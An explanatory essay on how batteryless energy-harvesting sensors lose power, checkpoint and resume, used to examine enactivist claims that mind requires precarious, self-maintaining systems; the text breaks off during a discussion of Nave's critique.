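# Batteryless energy-harvesting devices as tests of energetic precariousness

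## Batteryless devices, metabolism and the idea of precariousness

A batteryless device is a small computer or sensor that runs on energy from its surroundings, such as light, radio waves, heat or movement. It stops when that energy runs short and starts again when enough returns. Engineers build these devices for places where batteries are hard to change. The devices also bear on the philosophy of life and mind, because some philosophers hold that only a system that must keep itself going, and could fail to, can have a mind. They call this condition precariousness.

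In *Wind dispersal of battery-free wireless devices* (2022), Iyer, Gaensbauer and colleagues described a University of Washington sensor that weighs about 30 milligrams and that the wind can carry 50 to 100 metres, like a dandelion seed. After it lands, solar cells power its electronics. It measures temperature, humidity, pressure or light, and sends its readings by reflecting a radio signal from a separate transmitter. In an outdoor trial, the sensors worked for four and a half hours and stopped at sunset. They started again after sunrise, or "turned themselves back on the next morning", as the university's electrical and computer engineering department put it in its news story *Tiny battery-free devices float in the wind like dandelion seeds* (2022).

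A batteryless sensor powered by light is energetically precarious in the sense that its continued working depends on an energy flow that may stop. A mouse also needs a steady supply of energy, and starving is bad for the mouse. But the sensor, like a wall clock, is expected to start again intact, and when a clock runs down, this is a nuisance to its owner and not a misfortune for the clock. This leaves open whether anything is at stake for the sensor itself when the light goes. Whether this loose kind of precariousness has much to do with the stricter kind that philosophers have in mind depends on how the device works and on what living things do with their energy.

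### How ambient energy runs a small computer

Energy harvesting means turning ambient energy into electricity. Solar cells harvest light, antennas harvest radio waves, and other devices harvest vibration, flowing air or water, or the temperature difference between two surfaces. These sources differ physically but pose the same engineering problem. *Energy-adaptive Buffering for Efficient, Responsive, and Persistent Batteryless Systems* (2024) describes ambient power as unpredictable, changeable and often scarce compared with what the electronics consume while running.

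The device therefore needs to collect energy before using it. It does this with a capacitor, which holds electric charge on two conducting surfaces separated by an insulator. A capacitor charges and discharges quickly but stores far less energy than a battery of similar size. The energy it holds is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Iyer and colleagues tried two capacitors, the larger of which has a capacitance of 100 microfarads. A small circuit keeps the rest of the sensor off until the voltage reaches 3.3 volts, at which point the larger capacitor holds about half a thousandth of a joule.

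In the dark, the stored energy would not run the sensor through a night at any setting. With four kinds of measurement every second, the sensor draws about 254 microwatts and would exhaust the store in roughly two seconds. In the lowest-power mode the team measured, with one reading of either temperature or humidity every ten seconds, it draws 2.8 microwatts and could last a little over three minutes. Both times are overestimates, because the sensor switches off before the capacitor is empty.

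Capacitors also age. In *Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for Timekeeping in Intermittent Computing Systems*, Maruszewski, Duffee and colleagues (2026) point out that repeated charging and discharging can cut a capacitor's capacity by as much as half within a year, which is a serious problem for equipment that has to run unattended for several years.

When the sensor loses power, its hardware survives, along with anything stored in non-volatile memory, such as the flash memory used in phones. The sensor's program has to be stored there so that it can run again in the morning. Volatile memory, which holds the values a program is currently working on, keeps its contents only while current flows. An unfinished calculation is therefore lost unless the program has saved a copy of its working state, called a checkpoint, in non-volatile memory.

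### What organisms do with energy

Like batteryless devices, living things run on outside energy. They continuously use energy and matter to rebuild their own bodies, a process biologists call metabolism. A cell takes in nutrients and breaks some of them down to release energy. It uses that energy to make new molecules, including those that form its membrane and the enzymes that break down more nutrients. All these parts decay, so the cell has to keep replacing them.

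People use the word "metabolism" more loosely than this, which matters when discussing machines. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguished three uses of the word while asking whether computer programs that imitate living things could really be alive. In the weakest, metabolism means only that a thing needs energy to exist and persist. In a stronger use, each creature also has or collects its own finite supply of energy, uses it for what it does, and dies when it runs out and can get no more. Boden's example is Elmer and Elsie, a pair of robots that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built around 1950 and called tortoises. They moved about the floor on electric power and periodically stopped to recharge their batteries. She allowed that such robots could be called alive by this standard.

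But the standard takes the creature's body for granted, whereas much of biology tries to explain how bodies form and last. Boden's strongest sense of metabolism, the one biologists use, requires the organism to spend energy and matter on building and maintaining its own body. By that definition she excluded every robot researchers of her day had in view, including those that behaved like insects, because engineers had built their bodies and nothing the robots did maintained them.

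Even so, metabolism resembles the electronics in storing energy for later use. Boden remarks that the simplest imaginable organism would take energy directly from its environment whenever it needed some, and so would be helpless when none was available, as a computer is in a power cut. Organisms that could store a little surplus would have had a great advantage. Cells now convert energy into a few common "currencies", the best known being the molecule ATP, which can power almost any process inside them. The capacitor gives a sensor a similar buffer, but the sensor uses its energy for measurements and radio messages, while the cell uses its energy for similar activities and also to build more of itself.

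### The claim about minds

The question of what is at stake for a sensor matters because of the claim that mind requires a living or life-like system, one that must act to go on existing. Its main supporters belong to the enactive tradition in cognitive science, which grew out of work by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela on how cells produce themselves. The philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo have developed the tradition furthest. Thompson, in *The Enactive Approach*, describes a living body as a network of processes that keep one another going and that would each run down if the others stopped. Such a system is always decaying and must constantly "buy time" by drawing on the world around it. It therefore has needs, and things around it can be good or bad for it. Thompson's example is a bacterium that swims towards sucrose. Sucrose counts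 as food because the bacterium has a metabolism to feed, not because of its chemistry alone. On this view, meaning begins with such needs, and a system that never had to keep itself going would have no reason to treat one state of the world as better than another.

Proponents of this view differ in how far they take it. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asked what could make a robot's interactions with the world meaningful to the robot, and looked for the answer in the continuity between life and mind. Others make a claim about experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out the position that nothing matters to a system with nothing at stake, and that there is nothing it is like to be such a system. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, argues more cautiously that some biological features of life help to explain subjective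 experience. Functionalists, who identify mental states by the role they play rather than by what plays it, disagree with all of them. They reply that evolution happened to produce minds in self-maintaining bodies, and that the right processing could produce a mind elsewhere.

### Three questions

Talk about survival in machines tends to run three questions together, and a device may get a different answer to each.

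Knowing that a device depends on energy tells us little, because nearly everything that does anything depends on energy. Boden gives the example of a volcano, which involves enormous amounts of energy and could not exist without it, but does not collect, store or budget any, except in a loose metaphor. Some researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to create or imitate life with computers and robots, gave more weight to energy dependence. They pointed out that their virtual creatures need a physical computer, and that pulling the plug destroys them. Boden replied that this shows only that the creatures depend on energy.

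A device depends on its own activity only if something it does helps to keep it going, so the arrival of energy is not enough. A tortoise that never went back to its charger would soon have stopped, whereas the sun rises on the Washington sensor whatever the sensor did the day before. But the sensor does affect how long it runs. It switches off before the capacitor drains completely, and it can sleep between readings to make a small supply last longer. Anyone who applies the test has to decide whether such measures count as keeping oneself going or only as using energy sparingly.

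A machine can stop working without ceasing to exist. A robot tortoise with flat batteries was still intact, and a person with a charger could set it moving again. A cell whose metabolism has stopped for good loses its membrane, and its contents drift into the surroundings. Whether a batteryless device ceases to exist when it stops working depends on what "the device" means. If it means the solar cells, the chip and the wiring, an outage leaves all of it in place. If it means the running program, with the values in its volatile memory, an outage ends it, and a restart begins another run or resumes from a saved copy. Two people could agree about everything that happened at sunset and still disagree about whether the device ceased to exist, because they meant different things by "the device".

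Energetic precariousness requires only that the answer to the question about energy is yes and that the supply can fail. The enactive condition concerns what would happen to a system's processes without the system's own activity. That condition may not be a single property. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, divide precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They illustrate each with a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of a simple computer simulation called the Game of Life.

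### Why test devices without batteries

One could ask the same questions about a laptop or a server. Both need electricity and, as Boden observed of computer models, are vulnerable to power cuts. But mains power seldom fails, and people treat its failures as accidents, so asking what a server would lose without power is mostly a thought experiment. By contrast, Maruszewski and colleagues write that frequent power failures are the norm with harvested energy.

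Batteryless devices can stop hundreds of times an hour, even when their energy source is constant. *A Wind Energy Powered Wireless Temperature Sensor Node* describes a sensor in a wind tunnel whose harvester took about nine seconds to charge the capacitor, which the electronics then drained in four. The sensor stopped about 275 times an hour, although the wind blew steadily at 11.2 metres per second, because it used energy faster than the harvester could gather it. *Sensing, Computing, and Communication for Energy Harvesting IoTs* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that, at the extreme, some devices lose power several times per second.

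Batteryless devices have two further advantages as test cases. First, each has its own small energy store, which its own work uses up, whereas a program in a data centre shares its supply with thousands of others. This brings the device closer to Boden's notion of an individual energy supply. Second, the devices are so simple that it is much easier to judge whether anything matters to them than it would be with a fluent chatbot. The programs that Iyer and colleagues list for their sensors take up between 608 and 922 bytes, less than a page of plain text. Nobody is likely to credit such a program with thoughts because of what it can do, so any case for saying that something matters to it has to rest on its energy supply and on how it copes when the supply fails.

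Batteryless devices vary in their exposure to power loss, though, and lacking a battery does not guarantee it. *Managing Task Execution for Unknown Workloads in Batteryless IoT* (2026) compares ways of deciding when a device with a large capacitor, of 0.5 to 10 farads, should run its tasks. Two of the methods, a fixed setting of 3.45 volts and a software agent that learns, eliminated power failures for the vast majority of capacitor sizes. Even the smallest capacitor in that comparison has 5,000 times the capacitance of the larger one on the Washington sensor. Designers can therefore partly choose how often a batteryless device loses power, within the limits of weight, cost and charging time.

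## How a batteryless device runs, loses power and resumes

Most small batteryless devices use energy faster than they gather it, so they work in short bursts and recharge in between. Intermittent computing means running a program across these bursts so that it still finishes correctly. The hard part is restarting with the right information in memory.

### The power cycle

A cycle begins with the processor off and the harvester charging the capacitor. When the capacitor reaches a set turn-on voltage, a switching circuit connects the processor, which starts up and runs the program, draining the capacitor. When the voltage falls to the turn-off voltage, the processor can no longer work reliably and stops. The device loses everything in volatile memory, and the capacitor begins to charge again.

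The turn-on voltage has to be well above the turn-off voltage. If they were equal, the processor's first instructions would pull the voltage below the turn-off level, and the device would turn on and off repeatedly without getting anything done.

Cycle length varies widely. *Alpaca* (Maeng, Colin and Lucia, 2019) describes devices that run for milliseconds and charge for seconds. It also reports that some radio-powered devices restart hundreds of times a second, well above the several failures a second mentioned earlier.

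Singla and Sarangi (2022), in *A Survey and Experimental Analysis of Checkpointing Techniques for Energy Harvesting Devices*, divide the cycle into four phases: recharging, restoring saved work, computing, and saving work again. They call devices that avoid the cycle altogether "energy-neutral". Such a device harvests at least as much energy as it uses over the whole running period, and stores enough to keep its voltage from ever dropping below the minimum. The large-capacitor devices that avoid nearly all power failures come close to this condition.

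### How much one charge can do

The processor cannot use the energy that remains in the capacitor at the turn-off voltage. The energy for one burst is therefore what the capacitor holds at the turn-on voltage minus what it holds at the turn-off voltage:

E = ½ × C × (V_on² − V_off²)

Here C is the capacitance, V_on the turn-on voltage and V_off the turn-off voltage.

A hypothetical device has a 100-microfarad capacitor, turns on at 3.0 volts and turns off at 1.8 volts. Its usable energy is ½ × 0.0001 × (9 − 3.24) joules, or 0.288 millijoules. Another 0.162 millijoules stays in the capacitor, where the processor cannot use it. The device draws 1 milliwatt while running, and its harvester supplies a steady 0.1 milliwatts. Seven square centimetres of solar panel would yield roughly 0.1 milliwatts under indoor lights, based on Singla and Sarangi's figures.

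While the device runs, the capacitor loses energy at 0.9 milliwatts, so one charge lasts 0.32 seconds. Recharging at 0.1 milliwatts then takes 2.88 seconds, so the device is on for a tenth of each 3.2-second cycle.

A program that needs two seconds of computing would take seven bursts, since six cover only 1.92 seconds. If the device keeps its progress between bursts, and saving takes no time or energy, the program finishes about 19.3 seconds after the first burst begins. If the device keeps nothing, the program restarts with each burst, runs for 0.32 seconds and loses everything, so it never finishes, however long the light lasts. Ransford, Sorber and Fu (2011), in *Mementos*, called such programs "Sisyphean tasks", after the king in Greek myth who had to roll the same boulder uphill forever.

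A larger capacitor would solve the problem for this program. With 625 microfarads, the device could run for two seconds at a stretch after charging for 18. It would still be on only a tenth of the time, because that share depends on the power coming in and going out, not on the capacitor's size. A long enough program would still run into the same problem.

Real devices can be more constrained than this one. Ransford and colleagues worked with the WISP, a small computer powered by radio waves from a reader for electronic tags. Its 10-microfarad capacitor stores about 100 microjoules, while the two AA batteries in a comparable wireless sensor store more than 20,000 joules. They thought it reasonable to expect a power failure about every 100 milliseconds.

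### Ways of saving progress

Designers differ over when a device should save its progress to non-volatile memory and how much it should copy.

Some systems monitor the voltage to decide when to save their progress. In Mementos, the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor, adds energy checks at points such as the end of each pass through a loop. If a check finds the voltage below a threshold, the program writes a checkpoint containing the registers (the processor's own few storage slots, including the one that marks the current instruction), the stack (the working values of functions in progress) and the program's global variables. The program code is already in non-volatile memory, so it doesn't need copying. After an outage, start-up code finds the latest checkpoint, copies it back and continues from there.

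The threshold has to leave enough energy to finish writing the checkpoint. Ransford and colleagues give the example of a processor that draws 238 microamps, needs 17.5 milliseconds to write a 200-byte checkpoint, and cannot write to flash memory below 2.2 volts. If no energy arrives during the writing, the voltage on their 10-microfarad capacitor falls by about 0.42 volts, so saving has to begin before the voltage drops below 2.62 volts. Power may still fail halfway through, so Mementos writes the checkpoint's length first and a special marker last. Start-up code ignores any checkpoint that lacks the marker.

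Other systems place checkpoints when the program is compiled and do not measure the voltage. *Intermittent Computation without Hardware Support or Programmer Intervention* (Van Der Woude and Hicks, 2016) describes one such compiler, Ratchet, which adds checkpoints to existing programs without the programmer's help. It increased the running time of eight test programs by less than 60% on average. That is a substantial slowdown, but most of the programs would never have finished on harvested energy without Ratchet.

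A third approach divides the program into tasks, such as reading a sensor or sending a message. The device records its current task in non-volatile memory. If power fails during a task, that task restarts from the beginning. Once a task has finished, an outage cannot send the program back to it.

Watching the voltage requires a measuring circuit, and Van Der Woude and Hicks report that even a simple one can draw up to a third as much power as an efficient modern processor. Using tasks avoids the need for this circuit, but a programmer has to rewrite the program, and the device saves its work after every task whether or not power is about to fail.

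The choice also depends on the type of memory. *A Survey of Prototyping Platforms for Intermittent Computing Research* (Williams and Hicks, 2024) compares eight low-power processors. Williams and Hicks point out that compiler-placed checkpoints are small but very frequent, so they need fast non-volatile memory on the chip, which few commercial chips have. Half of the processors they tested used flash, which is slow to write and wears out. A typical device exhausts its flash within days or weeks, even in a voltage-watching system, which checkpoints infrequently. Newer types, such as ferroelectric memory (FRAM), largely remove the wear problem and take much less energy to write.

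### When running code twice gives the wrong answer

Fast non-volatile memory made it practical for programs to keep their variables there, where they outlast a power failure. It also exposed a problem, which three lines of code are enough to show. They add one to a counter:

```
r = count
r = r + 1
count = r
```

The variable `count` is in non-volatile memory and `r` is a register. Suppose the device counts how often a door opens, `count` holds 5, and the last checkpoint came just before the first line. When the door opens, the device copies 5 into `r`, raises it to 6 and writes 6 into `count`. Then the power fails. On restart, the device restores the checkpoint and runs the three lines again, but `count` now holds 6, so it writes 7 and has counted one opening twice.

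Restoring a checkpoint returns volatile memory to an earlier moment but leaves non-volatile memory as it was. Errors arise from this mismatch when a piece of code reads a non-volatile value, later changes it, and then runs again. A line that sets `count` to zero can run any number of times without harm, and programmers call such code idempotent.

Lucia and Ransford treated the problem systematically in 2015 in *A Simpler, Safer Programming and Execution Model for Intermittent Systems*, showing that saving only volatile memory, as Mementos did, was not enough. In their example, a counter marks where the next letter goes in a list. A badly timed power failure puts the letter in the second place and leaves the first empty, which could not happen in an uninterrupted run. Such timing is not rare, because power on these devices may last for only a few hundred to a few thousand instructions at a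 time.

DINO ("Death Is Not an Option") saves the volatile memory at boundaries that the programmer marks, along with a copy of each non-volatile variable that a rerun could corrupt. In the door example, it would save `count`'s value of 5 with the checkpoint. After the power failure, it would restore that value, and the rerun would produce 6.

Lucia and Ransford tested DINO with three applications on three kinds of energy-harvesting hardware. One application classified movements as shaking or resting and counted each, and the two counts had to add up to a separately kept total. All three applications ran incorrectly on intermittent power without DINO and correctly with it, though they took 1.8 to 2.7 times as long.

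Ratchet prevents the error by placing a checkpoint between the read and the write, for instance after the second line. If power fails after the third line, the device resumes with 6 in `r` and writes 6 again, which changes nothing. If power fails before the checkpoint, `count` still holds 5 and the device can safely start from the first line.

Alpaca, a task-based system, gives the task a private copy of `count`. The real `count` stays at 5 until the task is complete, so a power failure during the task doesn't affect it. Alpaca then transfers the new value, and if power fails during the transfer, the device can repeat it. Alpaca makes private copies only of variables that a task may read and then write, which limits the extra work. Maeng and colleagues measured average speed gains of 4 to 5.2 times over earlier systems.

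A voltage-triggered checkpoint avoids the error only if the device does no further work after saving. If it saves before the first line and then runs all three on its leftover charge, the door is again counted twice.

Even these methods can fail when a program takes input from outside. For example, a task might read the temperature and set a flag called "hot" if the reading is above 30 degrees and a flag called "cold" otherwise. On the first attempt the reading is 31, the device sets "hot", and the power fails. On the second attempt the reading is 29, so the device sets "cold" as well. Both flags are now set, although no single reading could have set both. DINO and Alpaca protect variables that a task reads before writing, and this task only writes to the flags. Clearing both flags at the start of the task would fix the problem, but the programmer would have to notice the danger.

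Actions in the outside world are harder still to undo. A device that loses power just after sending a message may send it again. Lucia and Ransford concede that DINO "cannot un-launch a rocket or un-toast bread". They suggest placing a boundary immediately after such an action, so the device is less likely to repeat it.

### Making sure the program finishes

A program makes forward progress if every stretch of running time gets it closer to the end. Rerunning interrupted tasks correctly does not ensure this. In the illustrative device above, a task that needs 0.3 seconds just fits into the 0.32 seconds of running time. If the harvest drops from 0.1 to 0.01 milliwatts, the running time shrinks to about 0.29 seconds because less energy arrives during each burst. The task then fails just before its end on every attempt. Shorter tasks would avoid this but would use more of the energy to save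 progress.

Maeng and Lucia (2018), in *Adaptive Dynamic Checkpointing for Safe Efficient Intermittent Computing*, argued that programmers should not have to make this trade-off, because energy use varies with a program's input and surroundings. Their system, Chinchilla, adds more checkpoints to a program than it needs and switches some off while the program runs, according to the energy available.

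Later systems called RockClimb and Schematic split the program into regions before it runs, each small enough to finish on one full charge. At each boundary the device saves its work and waits until the capacitor is full. As long as the energy estimates are right, power never fails in the middle of a region and no code has to be rerun. Both systems choose the boundaries piecemeal, though. RockClimb extends each region until the next step would exceed the energy budget, while Schematic places boundaries along one path through the program at a time and does not revise them later.

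*BAO* (Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2027; released October 2026) chooses all the boundaries at once. An example in the paper shows why this helps. A program reads a number, computes a long list from it, adds up the list and outputs the sum. One charge is enough for any two neighbouring steps but not for three. RockClimb's method puts a boundary after the list is computed, so the whole list must be available after a possible outage. With the boundary before that step, only the number has to be saved. The program then needs another boundary after the addition, but there it only has to save the sum, which is also a single number.

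BAO starts from measurements of how much energy each type of processor instruction uses. From these it estimates the energy used by each block of the program, a block being a run of instructions with no branches. An optimisation program then selects where to put boundaries and which variables to keep in volatile memory. Volatile memory takes less energy to use, but its contents need saving. The aim is to minimise the expected total energy, which is the energy used to run each block and do any saving and restoring there, multiplied by how often the block runs and summed over all blocks.

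The main constraint is that on every possible path through the program, the energy used since the last boundary, including the energy needed for the next save, must stay within the budget. Using the formula given earlier with 3.6 and 1.8 volts, Kang and colleagues calculate a budget of 48.6 microjoules for a 10-microfarad capacitor. They prove that any solution meeting the constraints keeps every region within budget, although the proof relies on the energy estimates. BAO divides long loops into batches that fit on one charge, so that the device does not have to stop after every pass.

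The tests of BAO covered 13 programs, including encryption, sorting and activity recognition. On steady power with a 10-microfarad capacitor, BAO added 2.6% to the average running time of an unprotected program. It was 10% faster than its closest competitor, a version of Schematic given the same standard compiler optimisations, and reached 52% fewer boundaries.

BAO's advantage grew on intermittent power, which the team simulated by replaying ten recordings of energy harvested from radio waves. BAO was 1.7 times as fast as the improved Schematic and 17.8 times as fast as RockClimb. Every run of every system finished with the correct result, and none lost power in the middle of a region. However, the researchers had to write their own versions of both competitors, and they replayed the recordings at ten times their real speed to make the voltage drop more often, so the size of the speed-ups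 may differ on a device in the field.

With BAO, the device spent 91% of the time waiting for energy, 8% running the original program and less than 1% on BAO's additions. On average, a run waited at 23 boundaries but lost power only 0.8 times. A waiting device uses so little energy that it loses power only if the supply stays low long enough for leakage to drain the capacitor, and by then it has saved its work.

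### Neural networks on intermittent power

Neural-network inference means running a trained network on new input, for example to recognise a sound. It suits batteryless devices because sending a short result by radio can take much less energy than sending a whole recording. But it involves far more arithmetic than adding one to a counter. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 100 outputs needs 100,000 multiplications. Assuming each uses 10 nanojoules, the illustrative device would need four charges for this layer alone, ignoring energy harvested while it runs.

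Training can take place beforehand on steady power. Inference only reads the network's weights, the numbers set by training, so they can be kept safely in non-volatile memory even if code reruns. The running totals are more vulnerable. For each output, the device multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a total. If the totals are in non-volatile memory and part of this loop runs twice, some products count twice, as with the door counter, and the network may give a wrong answer with no outward sign of failure.

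One remedy is to process the multiplications in batches. The device keeps the total in volatile memory during a batch, then saves the total and its position in the loop together. If it saved only one of them before losing power, it would again repeat or skip products. Batches also ensure forward progress, provided that the device can complete each one on a single charge.

### What survives a power failure

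The table applies to a device with both volatile and non-volatile memory.

| Part of the device or its work | After a power failure |
|---|---|
| Harvester, capacitor, chip and wiring | Intact |
| Program code and trained weights in flash or FRAM | Intact |
| Variables in non-volatile memory | Keep their last values, even if the program was halfway through a set of changes |
| A complete checkpoint, or the record of the current task | Intact and ready for the restart |
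| A half-written checkpoint | Remains as a fragment that start-up code has to reject |
| Registers, including the one marking the current instruction | Lost, apart from any copy in a checkpoint |
| Stack and variables in volatile memory | Lost, apart from any copy in a checkpoint |
| Settings of sensors and radio | Usually lost, so the program sets them again at each start |
| Energy below the turn-off voltage | Remains at first, then leaks away |
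| Knowledge of how long the outage lasted | Missing, unless extra hardware keeps time |
| Messages already sent and other outside effects | Remain, and may happen again |

How much a device loses depends on both its design and the outage. Van Der Woude and Hicks designed Ratchet for devices whose entire main memory is non-volatile. A power failure erases little more than the registers in these devices, so a checkpoint can be small.

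## What precariousness means

A power failure erases a device's registers but leaves its wiring intact. Listing what the device loses does not show whether it is precarious in the strict sense, because enactive philosophers are interested in what keeps a process going.

In *The Enactive Approach*, Thompson and Di Paolo define precariousness as part of explaining what makes something a single thing, separate from its surroundings. They observe that people often settle such boundaries by convention, as they do for rivers and galaxies, but argue that a living body constantly makes and maintains the distinction between itself and its environment. They call such a system autonomous, and they define autonomy as operational closure combined with precariousness.

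### Finding a closed network

Di Paolo and Thompson offer a procedure for finding out whether a system is autonomous. A scientist picks some processes to observe, intervenes on them and watches what happens to the others. If she changes the thermostat setting in her laboratory, the room becomes warmer or cooler, but its temperature still holds steady. The setting has only a "contextual" effect on temperature control, because it alters the process without ending it. If she unplugs the air conditioning, temperature control stops, so the running of the air conditioning is an enabling condition.

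She then draws a circle for each process, and an arrow from one process to another wherever stopping the first makes the second stop. Finally, she looks for a group of processes in which every member receives an arrow from another member and sends an arrow to another member. Such a group is operationally closed. The air conditioning and the temperature control do not form one, because a steady temperature does not help keep the air conditioning running.

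A living cell contains such a group. Its membrane holds together the catalysts that speed up the reactions inside. Without the membrane, the catalysts would drift apart and the reactions would slow down or stop. The reactions produce the components that repair the membrane. An arrow therefore runs from the membrane to the metabolism, and another runs back. Real cells have many more arrows, but these two are enough for closure.

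The scientist's choices affect what she finds, and if she never looks at the membrane, she will probably miss the loop. Di Paolo and Thompson accept this but deny that it makes closure a matter of convention. Once the arrows form a closed group, further discoveries can enlarge the group, but only a change in the processes themselves could undo its closure.

A closed network can still depend on things outside it. Closure requires each process in the network to have support from within it, but doesn't limit how much support also comes from outside. A plant needs sunlight to photosynthesise, for example, and the sun would shine without the plant, but the plant's own processes still enable one another.

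### What makes a process precarious

Closure alone is easy to achieve. Di Paolo and Thompson mention cellular automata, grids of cells that change state according to a rule about their neighbours. Once such a grid has settled, each cell keeps its state because its neighbours keep theirs, so the cells form a trivial closed network. Di Paolo and Thompson add precariousness to exclude cases like this. A process in a closed network is precarious if it will "stop or run down" without the network's enabling relations.

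The addition matters because an arrow into a process means only that stopping something else in the network stops that process in the circumstances the scientist tested. Suppose that a lamp lights a room in the daytime while a motor holds a blind down over the window. Switching off the lamp darkens the room, so she draws an arrow from the lamp to the light. But if the motor stops too, the blind rolls up and daylight comes in, so the light depends on the lamp only while the motor is running.

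For this reason, Di Paolo and Thompson consider what happens when the whole network's support is removed. A process is precarious only if it could not continue "in the circumstances created by the absence of the network". A process that also has support from outside the network is therefore not precarious if that support alone would keep it going.

Breathing shows what this external-support clause does. Air normally moves in and out of the lungs because the brain drives the breathing muscles, and the brain needs the oxygen that the air brings. This airflow is precarious because it would stop if the rest of the body's processes stopped. A mechanical ventilator can move the air by itself. While it is running, the airflow is not precarious, because it would continue for a time even if everything else in the body had failed, but the person's metabolism is still precarious. Whether a particular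 process is precarious thus depends on its circumstances, and connecting a machine can remove precariousness from one process and leave it in the others.

Sunlight differs from the ventilator because it is necessary for photosynthesis but not sufficient. If all the other processes in a plant stopped, photosynthesis would end even though the sun still shone on the leaf. An outside condition makes a process non-precarious only if it would be enough to sustain the process without the network, so a system can depend on the sun completely and still be precarious.

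The exact wording affects some unusual cases. De Jaegher and Di Paolo's earlier definition (2007), quoted in Nave's *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), concerns what isolated processes would do "under otherwise equal physical conditions". If equal conditions include the blind staying down, the room goes dark without the lamp, and the light counts as precarious. The light does not count as precarious under the later wording, which concerns what would really happen after both the lamp and the motor had stopped. The later wording is more demanding because it allows for any outside support that the network had been keeping out.

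Neither version counts ordinary wear as precariousness. Di Paolo and Thompson grant that all material processes are precarious "if we wait long enough", but a condition that everything meets would distinguish nothing. They therefore require a process to stop because it has lost the network's support. A cell membrane meets this condition because it breaks down when the metabolism that repairs it stops. Corrosion in a copper wire does not count, because it happens whether or not the circuit around the wire is working.

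The processes in an autonomous system also restrain one another. Di Paolo and Thompson observe that any one of an organism's processes would kill it if it ran unchecked. Blood clotting, for example, seals wounds but would block healthy vessels if nothing limited it. For cognition, Di Paolo and Thompson also require adaptivity, meaning that the system regulates itself according to whether its condition is improving or deteriorating.

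### Why a program may only approximate it

Di Paolo and Thompson argue that functionalist methods, which describe a system by the roles its states play, can model precariousness partly but never fully. In their view, precariousness is the absence of anything in the system that would last well enough to do the closed network's job if the network stopped. They argue that this absence is not another state that can be added to a functionalist description.

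A programmer could try to represent this lack with a decay rule, for instance one that removes one per cent of a simulated cell's membrane at every step unless simulated repairs replace it. But the rule itself does not decay. According to Di Paolo and Thompson, whatever conditions correspond to the rule in a real cell would themselves be precarious. Adding a second rule to make the first one decay would not solve the problem, because the second rule would be just as permanent.

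Egbert and colleagues simulated bacteria whose movement depended on a metabolism, represented as a cycle of self-sustaining chemical reactions. Like real bacteria, the simulated ones moved towards substances they could metabolise and away from substances that blocked their metabolism, and they stopped seeking food when it was abundant. Di Paolo and Thompson compare models of autonomy to a fluid-dynamics model of a river, which can be accurate without being a river, but they suggest that a full model might have to be a material system whose own processes are precarious and closed.

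A functionalist could object that Di Paolo and Thompson's definition is already a description of roles. It specifies only what would stop if something else stopped, without mentioning carbon or proteins, so any physical system that fitted it would be precarious. Di Paolo and Thompson can accept much of this, since they allow a body's closed network to include artificial parts such as neural prostheses. But the simulated bacterium is still not precarious. The computer applies the decay rule regardless of how the bacterium is doing, because nothing that happens in the simulation helps to keep the computer running. A machine could still be precarious, but only if its own physical processes were.

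### What is built in and what needs upkeep

The Game of Life, a cellular automaton, is useful for testing these ideas because everything that happens in it is known. Each cell is either on or off. An on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off cell turns on if exactly three are. A square of four on cells, called a block, never changes. A glider has five on cells, and after four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal.

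Researchers treat the Game of Life as a toy chemistry. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* describes a cell turning on as production, turning off as destruction, and staying the same as maintenance. Gaul (2025) explains in *Biological Organisation and Viability* that one process enables another when its product becomes an ingredient of the other at the next step. Beer and colleagues (2024) followed these links to draw a glider's organisation as a closed graph. They used the graph to work out the limits of the glider's viability, meaning which arrangements of nearby on cells let it survive to the next step and which destroy it.

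Closure of this kind is common in the game. Beer had earlier found that blocks, gliders and blinkers (rows of three on cells that alternate between horizontal and vertical) all satisfy Maturana and Varela's two conditions for autopoiesis, or self-production, which are closure and a boundary. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) extends his result to every pattern that stays still, repeats or travels, as a working hypothesis without formal proof.

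A block even seems to fit the wording of Di Paolo and Thompson's definition of precariousness. Each of its cells has three neighbours that are on. If one cell goes off, each of the other three still has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on, and the empty corner turns on again at the next step. Stopping one cell at a time would therefore reveal no dependence. But a cell that loses all three neighbours goes off at the next step, so in that sense it cannot continue without the network.

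Yet nothing in a block is running down. The lone cell goes off because the rule turns it off, and the rule and the grid never need repair. Beer and Di Paolo use a similar distinction to separate three types of fragility (systemic, processual and thermodynamic). The types differ in what is "hardwired", meaning fixed in advance, and what is emergent, meaning that it arises as the system runs and will fall apart unless something keeps it up.

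In the ordinary Game of Life, the grid and the rule are hardwired and the glider is emergent. The glider exists only as long as the right cells keep turning on and off. Whether something is fragile therefore depends partly on what we take as given. If we ignore the grid, we see a glider that has to re-form at every step, but if we consider the laptop running the game, we see a machine that needs power and a glider that does nothing to affect the supply.

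One can also ask what keeps a physical system away from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which temperatures and concentrations have evened out and no further change occurs. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* describes Bickhard's interest in processes that stop existing when they reach equilibrium. His simple example is a candle flame, which lasts only while it is hot enough to burn and helps to keep itself hot by vaporising wax, drawing in fresh oxygen and removing waste products.

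The flame also meets Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, or comes very close. Burning produces the heat that vaporises wax, and the vapour fuels the burning. If either process stops, so does the other, and the candle will not relight itself even in fresh air. The two precarious processes therefore form a closed network, though few people would say that a flame has a mind or is even alive.

### Nave's argument for closure of constraints

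Nave, a philosopher sympathetic to the enactive approach, thinks such cases show that the definition is flawed. She starts from the enactivist aim of using autonomy to explain why organisms have goals of their own. The concept must therefore exclude machines and the weather, or it would imply that they have goals too.

Her next premise is that closure among precarious processes does not draw this line. She imagines a robot playing swingball, a game in which a ball on a string circles a pole. The robot's hits keep the ball circling, and the ball's return prompts the robot to hit it again, so each process stops without the other. One could even program the robot to adjust its stroke to the wind, which would make it look adaptive. Nave also mentions the water cycle and, following the philosophers of biology Moreno and Mossio, tornadoes and the rolling currents in a heated liquid.

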